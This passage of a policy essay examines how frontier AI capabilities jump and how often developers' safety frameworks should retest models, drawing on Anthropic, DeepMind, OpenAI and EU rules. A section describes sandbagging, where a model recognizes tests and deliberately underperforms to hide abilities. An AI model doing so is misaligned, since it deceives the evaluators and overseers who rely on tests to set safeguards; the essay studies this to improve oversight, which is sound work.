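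A small general improvement can also greatly increase success on long attacks. If the 32 steps of The Last Ones were independent and equally hard, a model would need to complete each one 96.3% of the time to finish 3 runs in 10. At 98.4% per step, it would finish 6 in 10. A model that became slightly better at detecting its own mistakes could therefore double its success rate without any new hacking skill.

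If general gains were the whole explanation, though, Mythos Preview should also have improved in domains far from code. Its results on Anthropic's biology tests were mixed. On two long virology tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 and 0.91, and Mythos Preview scored only slightly higher, at 0.81 and 0.94. On virology questions that include images, the score rose from 0.48 to 0.57. On CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, it rose from 0.67 to 0.83. The two long virology tasks left little room for improvement, and Anthropic gives no trend line for biology, so these figures can't show how many months ahead of trend the model was in biology.

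It may also be wrong to call gains in code "general", because training on code is specialized training too. Hacking depends heavily on reading and writing code, so training on code could improve hacking, just as it improved mathematics in *DeepSeekMath*. A safety tester who tracked only the amount of hacking material in a model's training would miss this effect. To separate these causes, Anthropic would have to train versions of the model with and without particular data, as O'Brien and colleagues did for biology. It has published no such experiment for Mythos Preview.

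### Mathematics, software and what domain indexes hide

Domain indexes also show persistent differences between developers. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that most generations of Claude have scored higher on software benchmarks than their general index predicts, and lower on mathematics. The mathematics gap may be closing, since it was less than a point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

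Lee reports the opposite profile for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Its general score was 166, its mathematics score a record 170 and its software score 164. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had a lower general score, 164, but a higher software score, 167.

GPT-6 Astra's general score was almost exactly on the trend line, which was at 165.8 in mid-September. Its mathematics score was 4 points higher than its general score, equivalent to about three and a half months of general progress. Comparing a model with its own predecessors, as well as with the industry, also matters. Claude models have been consistently strong in software, so one could lie above the industry-wide software trend while continuing Anthropic's usual pattern.

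Small gaps should be treated with caution because Epoch AI calculates a mathematics or software index from as few as two benchmarks, and even the general scores get revised. Fable 5.1 scored 164 in September, but Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it 166 in October, a difference equal to nearly two months of progress. A lead on an index also does not guarantee similar performance in ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two models at the top of the general index on tasks from Epoch AI's own staff, and neither met the standard expected of an employee.

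A more basic limitation of domain indexes is that they can't show whether one domain is improving faster than others in the long run. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty and steepness from a fit to all benchmarks, then recalculates only the models' abilities using the scores in one domain. This puts every domain on the scale of the general index.

Suppose every developer begins to train heavily on mathematics, and models improve at it twice as fast as at anything else. Models with a general index of 150 now score 12% on a mathematics benchmark, and models at 160 score 88%. The fit accounts for this by giving the benchmark a steep curve. A model that scores 88% therefore gets a mathematics index of about 160, the same as its general index, and the mathematics index rises only at the general pace despite the faster progress. If only one model had received the extra training, it would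 score much higher on mathematics than its general index predicted, and its mathematics index would jump.

The cyber index has the same limitation, even though Epoch AI first refits the general index with 34 additional cyber benchmarks. It can show that Mythos Preview stood out from earlier models, but not whether cybersecurity as a whole has been advancing faster than other domains.

A unit outside the index, such as human working time, avoids this problem. Using data from METR, a research non-profit, AISI estimates that time horizons for software tasks at 80% reliability have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, excluding Mythos Preview. Its estimate for cyber tasks before Mythos Preview was 4.7 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, separately estimated a doubling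 time of 5.7 months for hacking tasks since 2024, at 50% reliability. None of these figures suggests that models were improving faster at cybersecurity than at software engineering before April 2026.

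## How long should the assessment interval be under each reading?

A developer that has just tested a model for dangerous capabilities has to decide when to test again. The model may pass the danger level unnoticed if the next full assessment comes too late, but experts may spend weeks confirming that little has changed if it comes too early. The competing explanations of leaps lead to different intervals.

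### A simple rule

The following rule is an illustration and does not come from any published policy:

interval = (safety margin − measurement error − allowance for a jump) / growth rate − time needed to respond

The bracketed term is the number of points the model can safely gain through ordinary progress. Dividing it by the growth rate gives the time the model would take to gain them. The response time covers carrying out the next assessment and putting stronger safeguards in place, since the model may keep improving during that work.

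Suppose a model is 10 points below the danger level on an ability index, the measurement could be off by 2 points, and the developer needs a month to respond. These three values are invented. The earlier trend on Anthropic's index was growth of 13.6 points a year, and Claude Mythos Preview rose 5.8 points above that trend.

| Case | Points left for ordinary progress | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| No jump | 8 | About 6 months |
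| No jump, growth doubled | 8 | About 2.5 months |
| Jump of 5.8 points | 2.2 | Just under 1 month |
| Jump of 5.8 points, growth doubled | 2.2 | None |
| Jump of 8 points or more | 0 or less | None |

A jump of 8 points would use up the whole margin, so even an instant response would come too late. If responding takes a month, the limit is about 6.9 points, because the model gains another 1.1 points in that time. More frequent testing can't stop a jump that large from crossing the danger level. It only cuts the average time to detection from three months with six-monthly tests to about two weeks with monthly ones. To prevent the crossing, the developer needs a wider margin or has to catch the change during training, while it can still pause the run. Keeping a six-month interval while allowing for a 5.8-point jump would require a margin of almost 16 points.

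The interval should also shrink as the model gets closer to the danger level. With no jump, a model 20 points away could go about 15 months before its next test, but a model 5 points away should be tested again in less than two months.

A single number oversimplifies measurement error. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) treats an assessment as a range of tests, any of which may miss a real danger. In its example, the danger threshold is 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. With sensitive tests along the whole scale, testers detect a crossing after the model has gained another 0.5 points on average. With tests a quarter as sensitive, the delay is 1.5 points, and testers have just under a 10% chance of missing the crossing altogether. If those testers also have hardly any tests above level 6, the chance of missing it rises to about 40%.

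These numbers are also illustrative. If gains come in jumps, a model could jump past every test near the danger level, so testers also need much harder ones.

### Buffers and intervals in early safety policies

The first safety policies used similar reasoning but measured the interval mainly in compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0* (2023) called for an assessment at every fourfold increase in effective compute. It also set the tests to trigger slightly below the levels of concern, to limit how far a model could exceed them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* aimed for an assessment at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress, with a buffer large enough to cover the gap between assessments.

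When the margin and the interval are both multiples of compute, the terms of the rule multiply rather than add. A commenter on *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* guessed that Anthropic's buffer was meant to be at least sixfold. With a sixfold buffer, a fourfold interval leaves a factor of 1.5 to cover measurement error, jumps and any training that continues during the tests. Specialized training can exceed that factor, since the smallest Minerva model's gain on MATH was equivalent to more than a sixtyfold increase in compute.

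*Model evals for dangerous capabilities* gives two reasons for a buffer, and both match terms in the rule. Testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability, and the developer may need months of warning before the model reaches the real threshold. An Anthropic employee, commenting on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, acknowledged that the company's tests had significantly underestimated its models, but said the distance to the thresholds was large enough to make a crossing unlikely. The rule supports that argument only if the distance really is large, because a 10-point error is tolerable with a margin of 30 points but would use up the whole of a 10-point margin.

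### If leaps are artifacts of the score

If the underlying ability improves smoothly, the interval needs no allowance for a jump, and the rule gives about six months. But the developer has to estimate the growth rate from a continuous metric, because a threshold metric can be very misleading early on.

Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and the danger level is a 36% chance of completing it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the attack about 1% of the time. If its loss per step falls by 10% a month, its success rate will be about 4% after three months. A tester who extends that rise in a straight line will expect the model to take almost three more years to reach 36%. If the loss keeps falling at the same rate, the model will reach 36% in 11 more months, as a tester who tracks the loss would predict.

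The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* suggests measuring perplexity on scientific or technical text during training, when ordinary benchmarks may not work yet, and mentions partial-credit scores as another possible early signal. It warns, however, that nobody can yet reliably predict how a given benchmark improvement will translate into real-world capabilities. The measurement error should include that uncertainty. If it adds 3 points of error, the six-month interval falls to about three and a half months.

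Small models can help with the conversion. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) used models with at most a billion parameters to predict how well larger ones would reason. They measured how probable the small models found solutions written by frontier models, giving more weight to the parts that mattered most for the task. Across six reasoning benchmarks, this measure correlated more strongly with the performance of models of 1 to 32 billion parameters than the other methods they tried. The relationship also carried over to different pretraining data for models of up to 7 billion parameters, which is encouraging for specialized training. But a company building the most capable model in the world has no stronger model to write the solutions. For dangerous tasks, it would need human experts to write them, and it would have to keep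 those solutions secure.

### If gains are smooth in domain compute

If a score depends on how much training a model has had in the domain, the assessment interval should start when that training starts. A trigger based on total compute would usually miss that training. The largest Minerva run added 3% to PaLM's pretraining compute, so a developer could do a hundred runs of that size before total compute quadrupled.

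Anthropic's first policy counted a model as dangerous if post-training techniques costing less than 1% as much as the original training could give it the relevant ability. That would cover the brief practice that lifted the Pythia models above chance on MMLU. It would not cover Minerva's extra training (3%) or DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero (3.75%), and runs of that size are also far too small to set off the fourfold trigger.

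Effective compute can fill the gap if the developer estimates it from tests in the dangerous domain. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a later version of Anthropic's policy did this with automated tests. Whether a model reaches the trigger then depends heavily on which tests are used. A fourfold trigger based on MATH would easily have caught the smallest Minerva model, but one based on GSM8K might have missed it, because the gain there was worth only three to four times the compute.

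A more direct solution is to count the compute spent on the domain. Suppose a biology score rises by 4 points with each doubling of biology compute, and the remaining margin is 8 points after subtracting measurement error. The developer should then test before biology compute has quadrupled. Additional biology training reaches that point at 3% of the original total compute if biology made up 1% of pretraining, and at 0.3% if it made up 0.1%.

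Reinforcement learning on domain tasks should have its own assessment interval, because its growth rate may be very different from pretraining's. Khatri and colleagues could forecast a run only after seeing early results from the same model and method. A developer therefore needs to test the model soon after the run begins, even if the planned compute is small.

Some proposals already use training on domain data as a trigger for closer assessment, at least in biology. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for companies whose models are behind the most advanced ones, calls for more intensive evaluations when a company does special training on biological data. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar approach, in which developers may exempt models below a certain amount of compute from full assessments unless the models have specialized capabilities, for example from training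 mainly on biological sequences.

A schedule based only on training in the domain can also miss other relevant training. Training on code can improve hacking, and a larger general model learns more from the same domain data. It is safer to combine several triggers and test when the first one is met. Naver, a South Korean technology company, uses a simple version of this approach. It aims to run evaluations every quarter, or sooner if performance rises sixfold.

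| Trigger | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Every three or six months | A sudden increase in the pace of training |
| Total compute | Every fourfold increase | A small run aimed at one domain |
| Domain training | Every fourfold increase in biology compute, or the start of reinforcement learning on hacking | Improvement that comes from other domains or from better tools |
| Event | A new kind of tool, a release of the model's weights, or a score well above forecast | A jump that no visible event precedes |

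### If jumps are real

Real jumps are the hardest case, because the last test result gives little information about the next one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that arguments for a model's safety often assume that evaluators will see precursors before a dangerous capability develops. A jump without a precursor would make that assumption false.

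Experiments on small models suggest how short the warning could be. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten training runs of each size. One task was to continue a repeated string. All the models with 160 million parameters or more learned it, but at different times, and some smaller ones never did. Even the probability of the correct token, a continuous metric, stayed very low and then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints. For most of the run, checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart out of 143,000, so the jump took at most about 0.7% of training.

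Each task in that study was a single example, and scores on a benchmark with many questions would probably rise more gradually. Even so, a developer that tested only at the beginning and end of a run would not know when such an ability appeared. Testing at many checkpoints would reveal it sooner and give the developer a chance to pause, but it can't guarantee that the jump will stay below the danger level.

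Baherwani and colleagues found the relevant checkpoint by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 8 tests instead of 154. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model could use the same search to find which saved checkpoints also need protection. The search fails if an ability appears and then disappears.

Signals inside a model may give earlier warning than its answers do. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 very small language models that learned to copy a repeated sequence. Before they could do this, an attention head (a component that selects which earlier tokens to use) had to learn to look at the previous token. The timing of this head's appearance predicted almost perfectly which models would learn to copy first. The head appeared a median of 975 steps before copying did, or about 15% of the training run. A rule based on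 training loss ranked the models equally well but gave a median of only 50 steps' notice.

Across 80 runs with various settings, the internal signal typically appeared after 84% of the time it took the copying ability to emerge. If that proportion held for an ability that emerged five months into a large training run, the warning would come about three and a half weeks in advance, slightly less than the month allowed for a response in the worked example. But there is little reason to expect it to hold. Howe limits the claim to small models and to skills whose internal precursors researchers already know, and few dangerous abilities are likely to meet those conditions.

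Without a reliable precursor, developers can use specific events to trigger an assessment. The Frontier Model Forum suggests looking more closely at training runs that use a major new architecture or algorithm, and investigating at once if early indicators depart sharply from the pattern of previous models. It also notes that a new capability such as using a computer may need separate tests even if the model does worse on ordinary benchmarks.

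An allowance for jumps based on past models is still only a guess. OpenAI's o1 scored 8.4 points above the earlier trend on Epoch AI's index. A 10-point margin with 2 points of error leaves 8 points for a jump, which would not have been enough.

### Fine-tuning as a warning test

Fine-tuning a small or early model can reveal an ability before ordinary tests do. However, the forecasts that Snell and colleagues made this way barely reach far enough for testing at every fourfold increase in compute. Their MMLU forecast would have covered that gap, and their GSM8K forecast would have fallen just short. On CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a developer would have needed a new forecast roughly every time compute doubled. None of the forecasts would have covered a sixfold gap.

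The method needs no extra pretraining, since the checkpoints can come from a single run. The most useful fine-tuning sets often had only a few hundred examples. But Snell and colleagues found that part of the improvement after fine-tuning was probably trivial. On GSM8K, for instance, a model that always gives the most common answer in the training set scores 2.6%. Testers should count a fine-tuned model's score as a warning only if it is clearly above what such shortcuts can achieve.

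A simpler approach is to measure the margin from the fine-tuned model and skip the forecast. Suppose the original model is 10 points below the danger level and a serious attempt to specialize it raises its score by only 1 point, leaving a measured margin of 9. If the developer sets aside 2 points for improvements the attempt may have missed, instead of the full 5.8, the interval grows from just under one month to almost three and a half. If fine-tuning adds 6 points, however, the margin falls to 4, and the same calculation leaves no safe interval.

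A weak training attempt would make the jump allowance look unnecessary when it was still needed. Even OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss left out steps that might have made the model more capable.

### False alarms and the cost of testing

A full assessment can take up much of a short interval. The Frontier Model Forum reports that mostly automated comparisons with earlier models take days. Tests for a specific ability that might remove an obstacle to serious harm can take a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the results are worrying. Simulations of a whole attack with human participants are so expensive that the Forum suggests running them periodically rather than for each model. Outside testers often have little time. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR had 12 days with OpenAI's o1-mini and 6 with o1-preview before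 evaluations ended in September 2024.

An interval of less than a month is therefore impractical for full assessments, but lighter automated tests could run every week, with a full assessment following any unusual result. According to METR, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI similarly uses lighter evaluations at trigger points, which can depend on time, compute, stage of development or the tools a model can use.

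Frequent tests produce more false alarms. If a weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 74% chance of at least one in six months. With a monthly test the chance is 26%. If the developer waits for two alarms in a row on the weekly test, false alarms become much rarer, but a real warning arrives a week later. Waiting helps only if the errors are independent, and a badly designed test may give the same false alarm every week.

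False alarms can make real warnings easier to ignore. Bova and colleagues describe how a company facing a deadline might dismiss the first sign of danger as a false positive, then focus on tests that justify the dismissal. An alarm is harder to dismiss if the developer has decided in advance how to respond to it.

Reducing false alarms can also weaken a monitor. When Howe made looking at the previous token useful for other reasons, the internal signal gave false alarms in all ten models that could not learn to copy. Combining it with an early change in the models' behaviour removed those false alarms. In separate experiments, though, the monitor that best avoided false alarms under normal training gave little or no warning when the training method changed. This is a serious concern for specialized training, which changes the data and often the method. A monitor that has worked well through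 months of general pretraining may need to be checked again before a domain run begins.

### Gains after release

A model can become more useful to an attacker after its training ends, as users find better prompts, connect it to new tools and let it work for longer. OpenAI's safety framework, as METR quotes it, describes any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". In AISI's cyber tests, raising the token limit alone improved performance about as much as 13 months of ordinary progress.

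The same rule applies with a different growth rate. Suppose better tools and prompts add 4 points a year to a released model. If there is no jump, 8 usable points would allow an interval of almost two years, after subtracting the month for a response. Reserving 5.8 of those points for one very effective new tool would shorten the interval to about five and a half months. Published schedules are similar to this shorter interval. *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* describes retesting the company's most capable model every three months to account for progress in fine-tuning, and Microsoft's framework calls for a lighter check at least every six months.

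This works only if the developer can still respond. A company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict access or add safeguards. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so the public may learn from a later test, but the developer can't restore the margin. Before releasing the weights, the developer has to allow for everything others might add over the model's useful life, including specialized training on data the developer has never seen.

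### Models that recognize tests

All these calculations assume that a model does its best when tested. A model that recognizes a test might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's first policy mentioned that a future model might conceal its capabilities under some kinds of testing.

Suppose a model hides 5 points of ability. Testers measure a margin of 10 points and schedule the next assessment in six months, although the true margin is 5 and the safe interval is about seven weeks. If the model recognizes the test every time, testing more often and averaging the results won't correct the error, and the consistent scores may make the testers more confident in the wrong answer.

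Sandbagging could also make a model's ability appear to jump. If the model stops hiding its ability, or testers find a way around the concealment, the score will rise suddenly even though the ability was already there. An unexpectedly low score therefore deserves as much attention as a high one. The Frontier Model Forum recommends more thorough testing in such cases, since the cause may be a faulty test or deliberate underperformance.

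The EU's Code of Practice lists fine-tuning among the techniques that testers can use to reduce the risk of deception. If a little training on a task produces a much larger gain than it did in earlier models, the model may have been hiding an ability it already had, or it may just learn faster. Either way, the developer should use the higher score to calculate the margin.

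## Which reading do current safety policies assume?

The first safety policies from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, compared in the table, all used effective compute to decide when to test models. Training the largest Minerva model added 3% to PaLM's pretraining compute. The last column shows how many training runs of that relative size a developer could do before total compute reached the level that triggered testing.

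| First policy | Compute trigger | Other trigger | Minerva-sized runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than twofold | A major algorithmic breakthrough | About 33 |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Fourfold | Three months | 100 |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Sixfold | Three months of fine-tuning progress | About 167 |

Such multiples make sense if dangerous abilities rise smoothly with general training. Whether a single training run on biology would reach such a multiple depends on which tests the developer uses to estimate effective compute. All three companies have since replaced the multiples, mostly with rules that require someone to judge whether a model has improved a lot.

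### Anthropic's move from compute to the calendar

In October 2024, Anthropic kept its fourfold trigger but extended the time limit from three months to six. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the three-month limit had forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more comprehensive testing and better methods. Anthropic had also recently missed the limit by three days, and its staff had used the extra time to improve how they drew out the model's abilities.

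The same revision removed a requirement for a sixfold buffer between a tested model and the danger level. Anthropic had never designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer, and had relied instead on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal for now because "capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale", but said that it might need quantitative predictions later. Anthropic did not say more directly than this which explanation of leaps its schedule relied on.

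The difficulty with the buffer also undermines the fourfold trigger. If nobody can predict how much closer to danger a fourfold increase in effective compute brings a model, there is no particular reason to test after a fourfold increase rather than a twofold or eightfold one. Effective compute is also hard to measure, since no single value fitted Minerva's gains on both MATH and GSM8K.

By August 2026, Anthropic was less confident that capabilities change smoothly. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists possible sudden changes in relevant capabilities with scale as one limitation of its analysis of misaligned models (models that act against their developer's intentions).

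Version 3 of the policy, a complete rewrite from February 2026, has no compute trigger. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers its public models and some internal ones. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026 and was still the latest in early November, when *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discussed it.

The new schedule sets deadlines for publishing but not for testing. Each report describes the situation on a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. The August report, for instance, covered models up to 15 July and was released on 14 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). If Anthropic began using a model internally just after one coverage date, and nothing triggered an earlier analysis, the public might wait seven months to read about it.

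Anthropic gives two main reasons for the rewrite. It no longer wants to promise safeguards regardless of what competitors do, because the least careful developers might then set the pace. It also says that nobody can yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has become dangerous. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organization GovAI welcomes the added transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

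### Would a short biology run bring an analysis forward?

Anthropic must publish an analysis before its next Risk Report in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model it considers significantly more capable than any model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it finds that an internal model could pose much greater risks than those models, through misalignment or automated research. Anthropic then has 30 days to publish.

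Suppose Anthropic trained a finished model further on virology papers, adding 3% to its training compute. If it released the result, the first rule would apply only if the company judged the model significantly more capable. The policy does not define "significantly" or explain whether a large gain in biology alone would count. If Anthropic kept the model for internal use, the 30-day rule would not apply to its biological abilities, because that rule covers only misalignment and automated research. The 30 days begin when Anthropic reaches its conclusion, so a late test also delays the analysis.

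How large an advance Model 2, an internal model described in the August report, appears to be depends heavily on the measure. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it is only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general index, or a little over a month of progress at the earlier rate. But on a test of whether a model could replace Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suggests that the company may have specialized Model 2 for internal work. If so, a schedule based on the general index would have treated it as an ordinary small step.

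### A threshold defined by the trend

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is partly a test of whether progress has departed from its trend. A company reaches it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates to two years' worth of baseline progress in one year.

In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a baseline year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Over two such years, it grows by a factor of 9 × 9, or 81. Doubling the rate of progress therefore means growing 81-fold in a single year, not 18-fold. On an ability index, it means doubling the slope, so Anthropic's earlier trend of 13.6 points a year would have to rise to about 27.

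The faster pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. "Sustained" means over at least three generations of models, so a single large leap in the past can't raise the threshold. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and likely that the trend would lead to further acceleration.

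Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, if compute still grows threefold in a year, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient for the combined gain to reach 81-fold. That is three years of algorithmic progress at the usual threefold a year. Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so under a simple economic model their work would have to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because the easiest improvements run out sooner when progress is fast. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

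Anthropic has revised the definition twice since February. In April it clarified that the doubling refers to capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it decided that progress at a constant or slowing pace would not count, even if AI was making it much faster than it would otherwise have been. Suppose progress would have slowed to 5 points a year without AI, but AI tools keep it at 13.6. AI has nearly tripled the pace, but the threshold isn't met because progress is still on its earlier trend.

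Mowshowitz finds the new wording harder to parse but acceptable. His broader objection is that a company whose model crosses a threshold in an apparently harmless way will probably change the threshold. He wants companies to need stronger reasons for changing a rule, especially when they are about to trigger it. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, and that this has been hard to define in measurable terms.

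The threshold would miss most leaps from specialized training because it refers to aggregate capabilities. If biology made up a tenth of an index, a 15-point jump in biology would raise the total by only 1.5 points, while doubling a year's progress would require 13.6 extra points. A jump across many domains could cause a false alarm. Over a few months, the pace can look as if it has at least doubled, as it did in the slope ratios for Mythos Preview, even if the old pace then resumes. The requirement that further acceleration be likely guards against this, but it depends on a forecast.

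### When did Anthropic cross it?

The people with the best access to the evidence have disagreed about whether the threshold had been crossed. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic nevertheless leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

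A second METR study looked at progress up to October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the study's central estimate as about twice the earlier rate, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The interval is too wide to settle the matter, since it runs from well below the threshold to well above it.

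On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. In a document published the day before, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though the company was uncertain.

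The policy allows such a decision because it covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. Zinner explains that this matters because the research behind benchmark scores is already finished by the time they show a faster trend, and Anthropic has acknowledged failing to notice an earlier acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders can't check the forecasts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

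If a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold, and the public version leaves out important information, an outside reviewer must see the full version and publish an opinion. The interval between reports stays at three to six months, even though doubling the growth rate in the worked example above cut the safe interval from six months to about two and a half.

Outside evaluators who work inside a company might notice a change that happens between reports. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would require such evaluators, along with risk assessments, testing and limits on the speed of AI development. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company has already begun working with such evaluators, who are meant to have access similar to an employee's. With that access, they could learn of a biology run when it starts rather than when its results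 are reported.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind dropped its sixfold and three-month figures in the second version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in February 2025. It instead promised regular "early warning" tests, each with an alert level low enough that a model would reach it before becoming dangerous. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or lower the alert level. The policy still assumes that ability rises gradually enough for the alert to come first, but it allows for changes in pace.

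The framework also calls for testing models that might show an exceptional increase in capability over earlier ones. Its third version, from September 2025, adds a risk assessment when a new frontier model is first released, and another for later versions of that model that have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. Cheap training in biology could lead to a full assessment, but only if someone tests the model on biology and notices the improvement.

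OpenAI's original twofold trigger was the strictest of the three and the only one to mention algorithmic breakthroughs, but the company replaced it in April 2025. Its Preparedness Framework now applies to any new or updated release with a plausible chance of reaching a danger level that existing safeguards don't address. Examples include new frontier models, major changes such as releasing a model's weights, and small updates with "unexpectedly significant" increases in capability.

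That last example is a test for an off-trend gain, and in principle it could catch Minerva-sized runs. But OpenAI can call an increase unexpected only if it had a forecast and has measured the updated model. For measurement, the framework combines automated tests, which staff can run often, with slower expert investigations, but it doesn't say how to make the forecast. If a developer expected a large gain because it had trained the model heavily on biology, it might not find the result unexpected, although the model would be just as dangerous. The broader condition, a plausible chance of reaching a danger level, is the better safeguard in that case.

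### The European code

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers that sign it can meet their duties for such models. These developers choose their own trigger points for the code's lighter evaluations. The triggers can depend on time, training compute, who has access to the model, or how much compute it uses when answering.

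The code does not prescribe a multiple of compute. A developer could make the start of reinforcement learning on biology a trigger point, which would fit the view that gains follow domain compute. Another could base its trigger points only on total compute and miss the same training run. The code is therefore compatible with any of the explanations of leaps, depending on the trigger points in each company's framework.

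The code's reporting duties are more definite. A developer must update its report on a model when it has reason to believe that the original case for the model's safety no longer holds. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish the update before releasing the changed version in the EU. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, for example when the model's abilities and tools haven't changed or a more capable model will follow within a month. A specialized model with much stronger biological skills should trigger the first duty, but only once the developer has noticed those skills.

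A compute threshold also applies when another company does the specializing. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If an outside company had trained the Minerva models, even the smallest, which added 21% to the original compute, would have fallen below that threshold despite its large gain on MATH.

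### A lower threshold for biological sequences

The United States had one rule that set different compute thresholds by domain. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the government, along with the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

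Smaller developers could easily reach the lower threshold. One hundred Nvidia A100 chips running at their rated speed would perform 10^23 operations in about five weeks, though real training is slower. ESM3, a protein model released by the company EvolutionaryScale in 2024, used about ten times that many operations. The general threshold was about a hundred times higher than ESM3's total, so it would not have required the model to be reported.

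The rule's lower threshold reflected the fact that a small amount of compute can matter more when a developer concentrates it on one domain, but it applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences. Suppose a company had a general model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations and added 10^23 operations on DNA sequences. The company would not have had to report its model, because sequences made up only 0.2% of the training and the total was still below 10^26, whereas a laboratory that spent slightly more than 10^23 on DNA alone would have had to report. The company's model might well be more useful to an attacker than the laboratory's, since it could also explain the results and help plan the experiments. Further training on virology papers would not have counted towards the lower threshold either, because papers are text, not sequence data.
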